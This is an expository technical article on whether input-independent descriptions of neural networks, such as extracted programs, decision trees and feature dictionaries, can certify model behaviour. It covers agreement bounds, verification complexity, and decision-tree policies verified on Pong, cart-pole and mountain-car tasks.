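# Can input-independent descriptions of a model certify its behavior?

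## What a global description is and what a certificate must show

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of its methods explain one output at a time, such as why a model rejected a particular loan application or ended a sentence with a particular word. A smaller group of methods produces a *global description*, an account of the whole model that should hold for every input in a stated domain. A global description may be a short program, a decision tree, a set of typical examples or a long list of internal features, and nothing in it depends on a particular input.

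Global descriptions interest safety researchers because a developer can test a model on a million inputs and still not know for certain what it will do on the next one. But an analyst can sometimes check a compact description completely, much as a programmer can prove that a ten-line function never divides by zero. What the analyst proves about the description holds for the model only if the model behaves as described, and showing this is a separate and often harder task.

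A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function φ, so its output is φ(Wx + b). One common φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that pass between layers are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but this does not reveal what the network will do across all inputs.

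A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates these vectors through a stack of blocks. Within a block, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vectors, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

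A policy is a rule that maps the state of an environment to an action. A neural network can serve as a policy. In adaptive cruise control, for example, it might take in the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead and output an acceleration. Each action affects later states, so a small error can grow over time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) therefore defines a system as safe over a period of time if no state it can reach in that period breaks the safety requirement.

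### Four kinds of global description

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) defines a global explanation as one that reveals how a model makes its predictions "independently of any particular input". Only 4 of the 50 papers in that survey offered one, partly because the survey looked for work that justifies predictions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the original well on a task-relevant region of the input space, while a local explanation need only do so inside a ball of some radius around one input. So a global explanation always has a domain. For example, a description of a cruise controller might cover all speeds up to 130 kilometers per hour but not higher speeds.

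An *extracted program* is code that reproduces a network's computation. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find the most frequent character in a string. Their method rewrites a transformer as a program whose operations mirror the transformer's own, then prunes the parts that make little difference to the output. For a four-layer model, the program had 16,201,616 lines before pruning and three afterward. The three-line program counts each character and gives the highest score to the most frequent one.

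A *decision tree* is a series of questions that leads to an answer. For example, a tree might output "brake" if the gap to the car ahead is under 20 meters and shrinking. Researchers often get a tree by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the imitated network the teacher and the tree its surrogate.

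*Prototypes* are stored typical examples. A prototype classifier might label a photograph of a bird by finding the stored example it most resembles. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) lists prototypes under local explanation, since one use for them is to show a person cases similar to the current one. They form a global description when the developer fixes the whole set in advance and the set, together with a measure of distance, determines the answer for every input.

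A *feature dictionary* is a list of directions in a model's activation space, many of which people can label. For example, one direction might be active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. A small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns the directions by reconstructing the model's activations as combinations of a few of them. Unlike a program or a tree, a dictionary does not predict outputs by itself. It describes the model's internal states, and someone still has to work out how those states lead to behavior.

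*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows how much easier it is to explain a single output than to describe the whole model. The researchers trained a set of readable features to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. Across a diverse set of prompts, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. (The test left out easy tokens, so the figure on ordinary text might be higher.) To study a single prompt, the researchers freeze the attention pattern and add back the exact error the replacement makes on that prompt. The two models' outputs then match exactly, but the correction applies only to that prompt. The researchers also examined the connections between features that stay the same across all prompts, which would be the natural material for a global description. These were often harder to interpret, because features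 that are never active together can still have large connection weights.

Explanations of single outputs also do not necessarily add up to a global one. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies a simple grammatical task, completing sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". It looks for circuits, which are parts of a network that are enough to produce a given behavior. The study traced a circuit for each prompt that three language models answered correctly. It found no single circuit for the task, because the circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt.

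### Specifications and certificates

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a model must or must not do, and on which inputs. Verifiers, the programs that prove properties of networks or find inputs that break them, need specifications in a strict form. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the standard form, which consists of a condition on inputs, a condition that marks outputs as unsafe, and the question of whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. "The controller never accelerates when the gap is under 10 meters" fits this form. Before a verifier can check "the model is honest," somebody has to define honesty as conditions on inputs and outputs, because the verifier won't do that.

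A *certificate* is a checkable argument that a model meets a specification, with its assumptions stated. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) builds certificates from a computation and a theorem. The computation takes a model's weights and produces a number. The theorem establishes that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true average score on a stated distribution of inputs. Running the computation on a particular model therefore gives a proved lower bound on that model's average score.

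Such a bound can be true but useless. "Accuracy is at least 0%" holds for every model, and researchers call a bound like this *vacuous*. At the other extreme, one can run the model on every possible input. Gross and colleagues could do this because their transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest, so there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each further number in the sequence multiplies the count by 64. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for a language model, but a good description might replace most of that work.

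Certifying a model through a global description takes two steps. The *property check* shows that the description meets the specification. The *agreement bound* limits how far the deployed model can differ from the description over a stated set or distribution of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an extreme example of what can happen without the agreement bound. In it, a feature dictionary has such large built-in offsets that the same harmless features are active on every input. The dictionary would pass any test of whether its features stay stable when someone rephrases a sentence, regardless of what the underlying model does.

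Some developers avoid the second step by deploying the description instead of the network. If a decision tree flies the drone, the property check on the tree is enough. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and activations, does not have this option because the network stays in use. Any conclusion about the description therefore needs the agreement bound before it can be applied to the network.

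### The transfer argument

Call the deployed model f, its description g and the set of inputs X. Suppose g meets the specification on X with margin m, meaning that for every x in X, any output within distance m of g(x) is acceptable. Suppose also that f(x) and g(x) differ by at most d for every x in X, and that d is smaller than m. Then f(x) is always within distance m of g(x), so f meets the specification on all of X with a margin of at least m − d.

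Suppose a network used as a controller must never output more than 1.0. An analyst proves that the description's output never exceeds 0.6 on X, which leaves a margin of 0.4. A second proof shows that the network's output differs from the description's by at most 0.1 anywhere on X. The network's output therefore never exceeds 0.7 on X, which leaves a margin of 0.3. If the second proof had shown only that the difference is at most 0.5, the two proofs would guarantee only that the network's output never exceeds 1.1, and it would remain unknown whether the output ever exceeds 1.0.

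If the specification compares two scores, for instance that "brake" must outscore "accelerate", the margin must cover the error in both. When each score can be off by 0.1, a lead of 0.4 in the description guarantees a lead of only 0.2 in the model. If the output is a bare label with no scores behind it, there is no distance to measure, and the model and description must agree exactly wherever the specification applies. Exact agreement is rare for neural networks but possible for some other models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that compiles a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, into one tree that computes the identical function, so d is zero.

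In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) applied this argument to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They compressed 27 of its networks from six hidden layers of 50 units each to two hidden layers of 10 units each. For each network, they computed an upper bound on the difference between the original's output and the compressed version's, enlarged the unsafe region by that amount, and checked whether the compressed network's output could enter it. In 18 cases it could not, so the original networks were safe. The other 9 cases were inconclusive, and direct verification of the originals found 6 safe and 3 unsafe.

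Whether a safe network was certified depended on the size of its difference bound, d. Every safe network with a bound of 0.0254 or less was certified, and none with a bound of 0.0369 or more was. The compressed networks are no easier for a person to read than the originals, but the same logic would apply to a tree or a program.

To bound the difference between the two networks in this example, Xiang and Shao merge them into one network whose output is f(x) − g(x), then compute the range of values it can produce. The merged network contains the whole original, so this step still requires analyzing the large network. For the first network they tested, checking the property took 463 seconds on the original and 0.2 seconds on the small version, but they don't separately report the time spent computing the difference. The formula printed in their 2023 paper also enlarges the small network's set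 of outputs by only half the maximum difference, which is too little to guarantee that the set contains the large network's outputs. If the large network's output is always higher by exactly d, enlarging the set by half of d misses some of those outputs.

The argument works for any set X, and in practice X is often small. Ladner and Althoff proved agreement bounds between GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its feature dictionaries. The dictionaries are global descriptions, but these certificates are local because each covers a single layer and only activations in a neighborhood of a given sentence and its paraphrases. The bounds grew looser in later layers. The differences produced by attacking the dictionaries also grew larger, so the looser bounds were not due only to conservative verification. Certifying the whole model would require chaining the layers together, and at layer 6 the neighborhoods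 were still about five times too small for that.

### Worst-case guarantees, statistical guarantees and estimates

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input in a stated set. The transfer argument gives one when both the property check and the agreement bound cover all of X. A *statistical guarantee* limits an average or a failure rate on a stated distribution, with a stated confidence. The bounds of Gross and colleagues are unusual because they concern an average but come from proof rather than sampling, so they need no confidence level. They still do not identify which inputs the model gets wrong. An *estimate without proof* is a number with no established limit on its error.

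Much of the evidence for global descriptions consists of estimates. Huang and colleagues count an extracted program as faithful when it makes the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of randomly drawn test strings. Meeting that threshold is good evidence that the program captures the main algorithm, but the program can still differ from the transformer on up to a tenth of the strings, and a safety specification may well concern those cases.

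More sampling can turn an estimate into a statistical guarantee. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from the distribution the model will face, compares the model with its description on each, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, n samples with no disagreement give a limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level. Unlike proof, this method needs no access to the weights and works for a model of any size.

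But in a system that handles a billion queries, a limit of 3 in 10,000 allows 300,000 disagreements. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion samples with no disagreements. The calculation also requires data that researchers had not seen when they made the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes how well an explanation fits such data from how well it fits the data available when it was made.

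The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. The inputs come from a different distribution when the model moves to a new group of users, or when an attacker searches for inputs where it departs from its description. Ten thousand samples without a departure therefore don't limit how often that attacker succeeds.

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits checked by sampling with circuits checked by proof in small image classifiers. One version of their search accepted a circuit if it matched the full network, within a tolerance, on sampled inputs. The other accepted a circuit only if a verifier proved the match for every input in a small continuous region around given images. When the researchers tested the sample-checked circuits over the same kind of region, only 46.5% of them matched the network throughout on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 9.5% on TaxiNet,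 a set of runway images. The proof guarantees a match for 100% of the proved circuits. These were only slightly larger, but finding one on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a sample-checked circuit. Current verifiers also cannot handle the largest models.

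## What theory says about checking whole models

The most direct way to certify a network is to run a verifier on the network itself, without using a description. Any proof then applies to the deployed model, so the analyst does not have to bound how closely a description agrees with it. Global descriptions are therefore most useful where direct verification fails. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, helps show where that is.

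### Verifying a ReLU network directly

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the standard verification problem for ReLU networks with linear constraints is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the linear constraints that define unsafe outputs. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input, but nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether such an input exists. A fast method would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

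The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three items, which are true-or-false variables or their negations, and a solution must make at least one item in every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU is then enough to evaluate a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Network inputs are continuous, so the construction adds ReLUs that force each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

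An unsafe network always has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely the offending input, but a safe network may have no short proof that it is safe. If every safe network had one, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. A compact global description would amount to a short proof of safety if a computer could quickly verify both the property check and the bound on how closely the description agrees with the network. So unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no such description, though the networks that people actually train might still have one.

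Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on 45 ACAS Xu networks, the same family that Xiang and Shao later compressed. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could miss faults between the tested points, whereas the proofs covered whole regions of the input space. For 42 networks, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. For 41 networks, they proved a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower; the verifier ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network was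 inconsistent with the lookup table it approximates. None of these results proves that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move afterward.

Verifiers now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and its specifications allow small changes to a chosen image, affecting anywhere from one to all 150,528 of its input values. The two image transformers in the transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. These figures describe the problems the tools were given, not all of which they solved. Parameter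 count is also a poor guide to difficulty. For example, one family of networks reaches 67 million parameters but has only two inputs.

One of the benchmarks, LinearizeNN, requires an agreement bound. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its description is a set of linear formulas, each for one region of the input space. The verifier must show that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout each region. The controller normally takes camera images, which would make the input space enormous. The benchmark therefore puts an image generator in front of the controller, and the combined network takes four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading error and two that vary the surroundings. The smaller input space makes verification more manageable, but any guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce.

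Even a direct proof depends on assumptions about arithmetic and software. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in their verifier for speed, and acknowledged that its answers were therefore not fully guaranteed to be correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. An AI coding agent largely built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, under the direction of two researchers over two months.

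### Transformers and inputs of unlimited length

The networks above have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer can in principle read text of any length, so a claim about all its inputs covers infinitely many strings. Theorists usually study simplified transformers that read a string and either accept or reject it. The basic question is whether the transformer accepts at least one string. If accepting stands for misbehaving, this is the question of whether the model can ever misbehave.

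Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that the question is undecidable for a common idealized transformer, meaning that no algorithm can take any transformer of this kind and always finish with the correct answer. Their transformers have detailed information about word order and use hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the question is undecidable even for transformers with two layers of ordinary softmax attention and no information about word order.

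Translating a transformer into a readable program doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. C-RASP is a small programming language, based on counting symbols, that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. Their proof relies on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. For any equation, one can write a C-RASP program that uses the count of each letter as the value of a variable and accepts only strings whose counts solve the equation. For x · y = z, an accepted string might contain three x's, five y's and fifteen z's. The program accepts a string exactly when the equation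 has a solution, so an algorithm that decided the first question would also decide the second.

The result also limits what testing can show about agreement. Suppose an analyst compares two C-RASP programs on every string up to some length and finds no difference. Yang and colleagues proved that no computable formula based on the programs' sizes gives a length that is always enough to rule out a difference on longer strings. This holds even for programs with only two levels of counting. For transformers whose numbers all have a fixed precision, such a formula exists, but the required length can grow exponentially with the transformer's size.

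Undecidability rules out a universal method, but it still allows verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown" and proofs about particular transformers. As with ReLU networks, the hard part is proving safety. If a program accepts some string, trying all strings in order of length will eventually find it. But for any sound proof system, there are C-RASP programs that accept no strings and that the system cannot prove accept none.

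A deployed model has a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs and the undecidability results do not apply to it. But exhaustive checking is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^4,699 strings of exactly 1,000 tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* gives the exact worst-case complexity of the problem with a length limit, which depends on how one writes the limit. If the limit is written in unary, with n symbols for a limit of n, the problem is NP-complete, as is verifying a ReLU network. If the limit is written in binary, so that a million takes only 20 digits, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. The unary version is closer to practice, because a tester has to write out the whole input.

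Fixed precision also makes the question decidable for many transformers, even with no limit on input length, but answering it can take a great deal of memory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string, or whether two of them agree on every string, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer.

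Their proof builds fairly small transformers that accept only the record of an enormous counter running from start to finish. The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10. A computer can check a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, in time polynomial in its size, but an automaton equivalent to one of these transformers needs a number of states that is doubly exponential in n. No real model could read such a long string, so the example doesn't apply when input length is limited, but it still shows that an exact translation can be far larger than the model.

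### The complexity of explanations

Other results ask how hard it is to answer typical interpretability questions about different kinds of models. Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees (and a slightly more general class of diagrams), linear classifiers and ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added questions about explanations that hold for every input. Four of the questions show the main pattern:

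| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features of a given input change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are there k features of a given input that fix its output, whatever the other features are? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are there k features that determine the output for every input? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
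| If some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive output? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means a reasonably fast algorithm exists. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", and experts believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. #P is the counting version of NP. ReLU networks are at least as hard to check as the other two models on every question. But trees are not always easier to check than linear classifiers, so it makes little sense to call a kind of model "interpretable" without naming the question.

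The second and third rows compare a local explanation with a global one. For trees and networks, the global one is easier. The smallest set of features that determines the output for every input is unique, because it consists of exactly the features that ever make a difference. Two inputs that differ only in one feature and produce different outputs are enough to show that the feature belongs in the set. For a local explanation, the analyst may have to search through many candidates. However, the global result concerns only which features matter, so it can establish that a controller depends on speed and distance but not that it brakes in time.

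*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a multi-layer perceptron contains a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one given input. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP. If the circuit must match the network on every input, even checking one proposed circuit requires ruling out a disagreement anywhere in the input space.

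They also proposed a more modest goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which matches the network but contains at least one component whose removal would break the match. To find one, Hadad and colleagues list the components in some order and remove them cumulatively. Removing none preserves the match and removing all of them breaks it, so at some point removing one more component breaks the match. A binary search finds such a point in about 10 checks for 1,000 components.

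Finding a circuit in which every component is essential takes more computation, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a network adds three components that compute a, b and b, where each is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The two b's cancel, so the output is a. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both b's does not.

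### Exact decision trees

A ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, so the agreement bound d is zero. A ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. The tree checks the state of each ReLU in order. Given the earlier results, each check is a linear test on the original inputs. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network reduces to a single linear formula. Each leaf contains the formula for one activation pattern, which is a complete list of which ReLUs are on.

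For a small example, take an input x between 0 and 1 and a layer with two ReLUs:

t(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. The first ReLU is on for every positive input, so only the second affects the count. With one layer there are two patterns, one on each side of ½. Now feed the result through the same layer again. The second layer's switch is on when t(x) is above ½, which happens when x is between ¼ and ¾. There are now four patterns:

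| Range of x | Switch in layer 1 | Switch in layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | off | off | 4x |
| ¼ to ½ | off | on | 2 − 4x |
| ½ to ¾ | on | on | 4x − 2 |
| ¾ to 1 | on | off | 4 − 4x |

Each further layer doubles the number of patterns. Twenty layers contain 40 ReLUs but produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, straight segments. Neighboring segments slope in opposite directions, so no two segments can share a leaf. Any exact tree with a linear formula at each leaf therefore needs more than a million leaves. A one-line program can describe the same network by applying t twenty times. So the minimum size of an exact description depends heavily on its form.

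The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns, but most are impossible because the network has only five inputs. A layer of 50 ReLUs can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, and each of the six layers can cut every existing region again, so the maximum is about 1.8 × 10³⁸ patterns. The true number may be far smaller, but this bound is too large to guarantee that the tree could be stored. Each leaf is easy to check, so the difficulty of verification comes from the number of leaves.

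### Trained networks and worst cases

A standard reply is that hardness results concern the worst networks anyone could construct, and trained networks are not such worst cases. The ACAS Xu experiments give this reply some support. The verifier of Katz and colleagues explores much the same tree of on and off states, but only as far as necessary. After it had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often followed without further guessing. For one of the specifications about an aircraft directly ahead, it needed 52,080 case splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. There is similar evidence for C-RASP programs. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) automatically found simplified programs and proved them equivalent to the originals for 15 of 18 standard languages, although no method can do this for every program.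 However, those programs were textbook examples and did not come from trained models.

The same ACAS Xu experiments also show that the advantage can disappear quickly. The verifier proved one specification for 41 networks but timed out on four others of the same size. Proof time also rose steeply with the size of the region. Around one test point, the verifier took 6 seconds to prove that input changes of up to 0.01 never alter the advisory, and about four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1. When Katz and colleagues tried to prove a similar property for all inputs at once, they succeeded only on small networks.

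The observation that most trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case is a reason to try verification, but it cannot be part of a certificate. If the verifier finishes, its proof is valid regardless of how hard other networks are to verify. If it does not finish, the observation guarantees nothing about this network. Training can improve the odds of finishing, and some developers train networks to be easier to verify. A developer can also look for structure in the trained network that shortens the proof, which is the idea behind compact proofs.

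The reply is weakest when whoever trained the network may have wanted to hide something, because cryptographic results show that some flaws can be infeasible to find even with all the weights.

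## Decision-tree policies that are verified and then deployed

A developer who cannot verify a network can distill it into a small decision tree, verify the tree, and deploy the tree instead of the network. This avoids the need for a bound on how closely the tree and the network agree.

Most research on this approach concerns reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error. The environment returns a number called a reward after each action, and training favors actions that lead to a higher total reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from policies trained this way. Several later studies build on it.

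### How VIPER extracts a tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to them. This often fails for policies, because a small mistake by the tree can lead to a state that the network never reached. The tree has no data for that state, so it is likely to make another mistake. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, avoids this by putting the tree in control and recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.

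VIPER adds a measure of how much each state matters. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s if the network stays in control. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total if action a comes first and the network takes control afterward. Each state then gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the pole is upright, a push in either direction does little harm, so the weight is small. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push ends the game, so the weight is large.

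Each round of VIPER has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Compute the network's action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states with probability proportional to their weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one question at a time.

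After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that does best in cross-validation.

High agreement with the network doesn't guarantee good performance, which is why the weights matter. Bastani and colleagues show this with a small example. A corridor runs left and right from the starting point. An exit near the left end leads to the largest reward, and the right end holds a slightly smaller one. The network goes left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the exit, but it walks past the exit and earns nothing. One that always goes right earns nearly the maximum, even though it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

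The weights also make the trees smaller. To get a perfect score on the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

### What the performance bound covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost J, which is the negative of the expected total reward over T steps. They start from an exact identity. In a given state, an action a costs V(s) − Q(s, a), so copying the network costs nothing. The tree's total extra cost is the sum, over all T steps, of the average cost of its actions in the states that the tree itself visits. From this they show that, after enough rounds and with high probability, at least one of the policies produced satisfies

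J(tree) ≤ J(network) + T·ε + Õ(1)

Here ε is the lowest average weighted error that any policy of the chosen kind could achieve on the collected states, and the last term stays nearly constant as T grows. DAgger's bound multiplies T·ε by the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. In the pole-balancing task, dropping the pole loses all later reward, so that amount can be proportional to T.

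The bound limits an average, so it cannot serve as a safety certificate, and any safety guarantee has to come from verifying the finished tree. A tree that drops the pole once in 100,000 episodes performs almost as well on average as one that never drops it. The proof also assumes that the error is a convex function of the policy's parameters, which means roughly that it has a single valley. A decision tree's error is not convex. VIPER uses CART as a heuristic, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the trees it produces.

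### Pong and the counterexample

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues described the game state with seven numbers, including the ball's position and velocity. The teacher network played from screen images and had a perfect average score over 50 games. The extracted 769-node tree also scored perfectly.

They then asked how much a given state could change before the tree chose a different action. This is easy to compute for a tree because each leaf covers a region bounded by simple inequalities. A standard optimization method can find the nearest point in every leaf that has a different action, and the smallest of these distances is the answer. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. They also ran Reluplex, the network verifier of Katz and colleagues, on the same states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth,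 although it searched for a much less precise distance. The tree's teacher takes images as input, so they ran Reluplex on a second network trained on the seven numbers instead.

A stable action can still be a bad one, so this test did not show that the tree wins. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that it wins because they had no equations for the game's dynamics. They therefore used a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses by missing the ball. The network learned to play this version perfectly, and so did a tree with only 31 nodes.

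The specification was that the controller never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1. The screen is 20 units high, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back up. It is enough to prove that the ball returns to the upper half within 40 steps from every permitted start. The same argument then applies again, so the proof covers a game of any length. Both the tree and the ball's motion follow linear rules within regions, so a computer can write the claim as a combination of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues gave these inequalities to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver.

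Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Examining this case, the researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. Separately, they tried making the paddle one unit longer. After either change, Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained. Each verification took under five seconds.

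Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote that the network did not fail from this starting position, and add that they cannot know whether it has other counterexamples. The counterexample to the tree was therefore no evidence of a fault in the network. The repair changed the tree (or the game), and the proof applies to the repaired system with the tree in control. It gives no guarantee about the network, which disagreed with the original tree in a situation that decides the game.

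### Cart-pole over 10 steps and over 200

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, and VIPER extracted a decision tree that matched the network's perfect reward with three nodes (one question and two actions). In 1.5 seconds, Z3 proved that the tree keeps the pole up for the first 10 time steps of a 200-step episode from every start in which all four numbers are between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion and does not account for the resulting error.

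König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show how much can go wrong after step 10. They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees and tried to verify each of them for 200 steps under the nonlinear dynamics. None passed. For 20 of the 21, simulations from 100 million random starts turned up at least one actual failure before step 200. Three of the trees had looked excellent in ordinary tests, with average scores of at least 490 out of 500, and the verifier confirmed that all three were safe for the first 10 steps. (The 2018 proof still stands, since it concerned a different tree and only 10 steps.)

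One of the high-scoring trees failed from 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of those starts.

König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve the policies. Their verifier represents the possible states as boxes or similar shapes. The tree's tests split these shapes into pieces, each with a single action, and the verifier computes which states can follow from each piece. It rounds all bounds outward, so a proof also covers the computer's rounding errors. When a piece reaches an unsafe state, the method traces it back several steps and starts half of the next training episodes from there. The researchers trained these trees directly on rewards, without a network to imitate.

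The method worked well on a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the 12 initial policies passed verification. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every standard starting position. Retraining without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no run reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average cart-pole score also fell, from 496 to 423.

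A policy can also meet its training goal but lack the property a developer wants to prove. Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the system returns to its resting point after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the extracted tree was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They then switched to a different teacher, a classical control method with stability guarantees near the resting point. They extracted a three-node tree from it, with a linear formula at each leaf.

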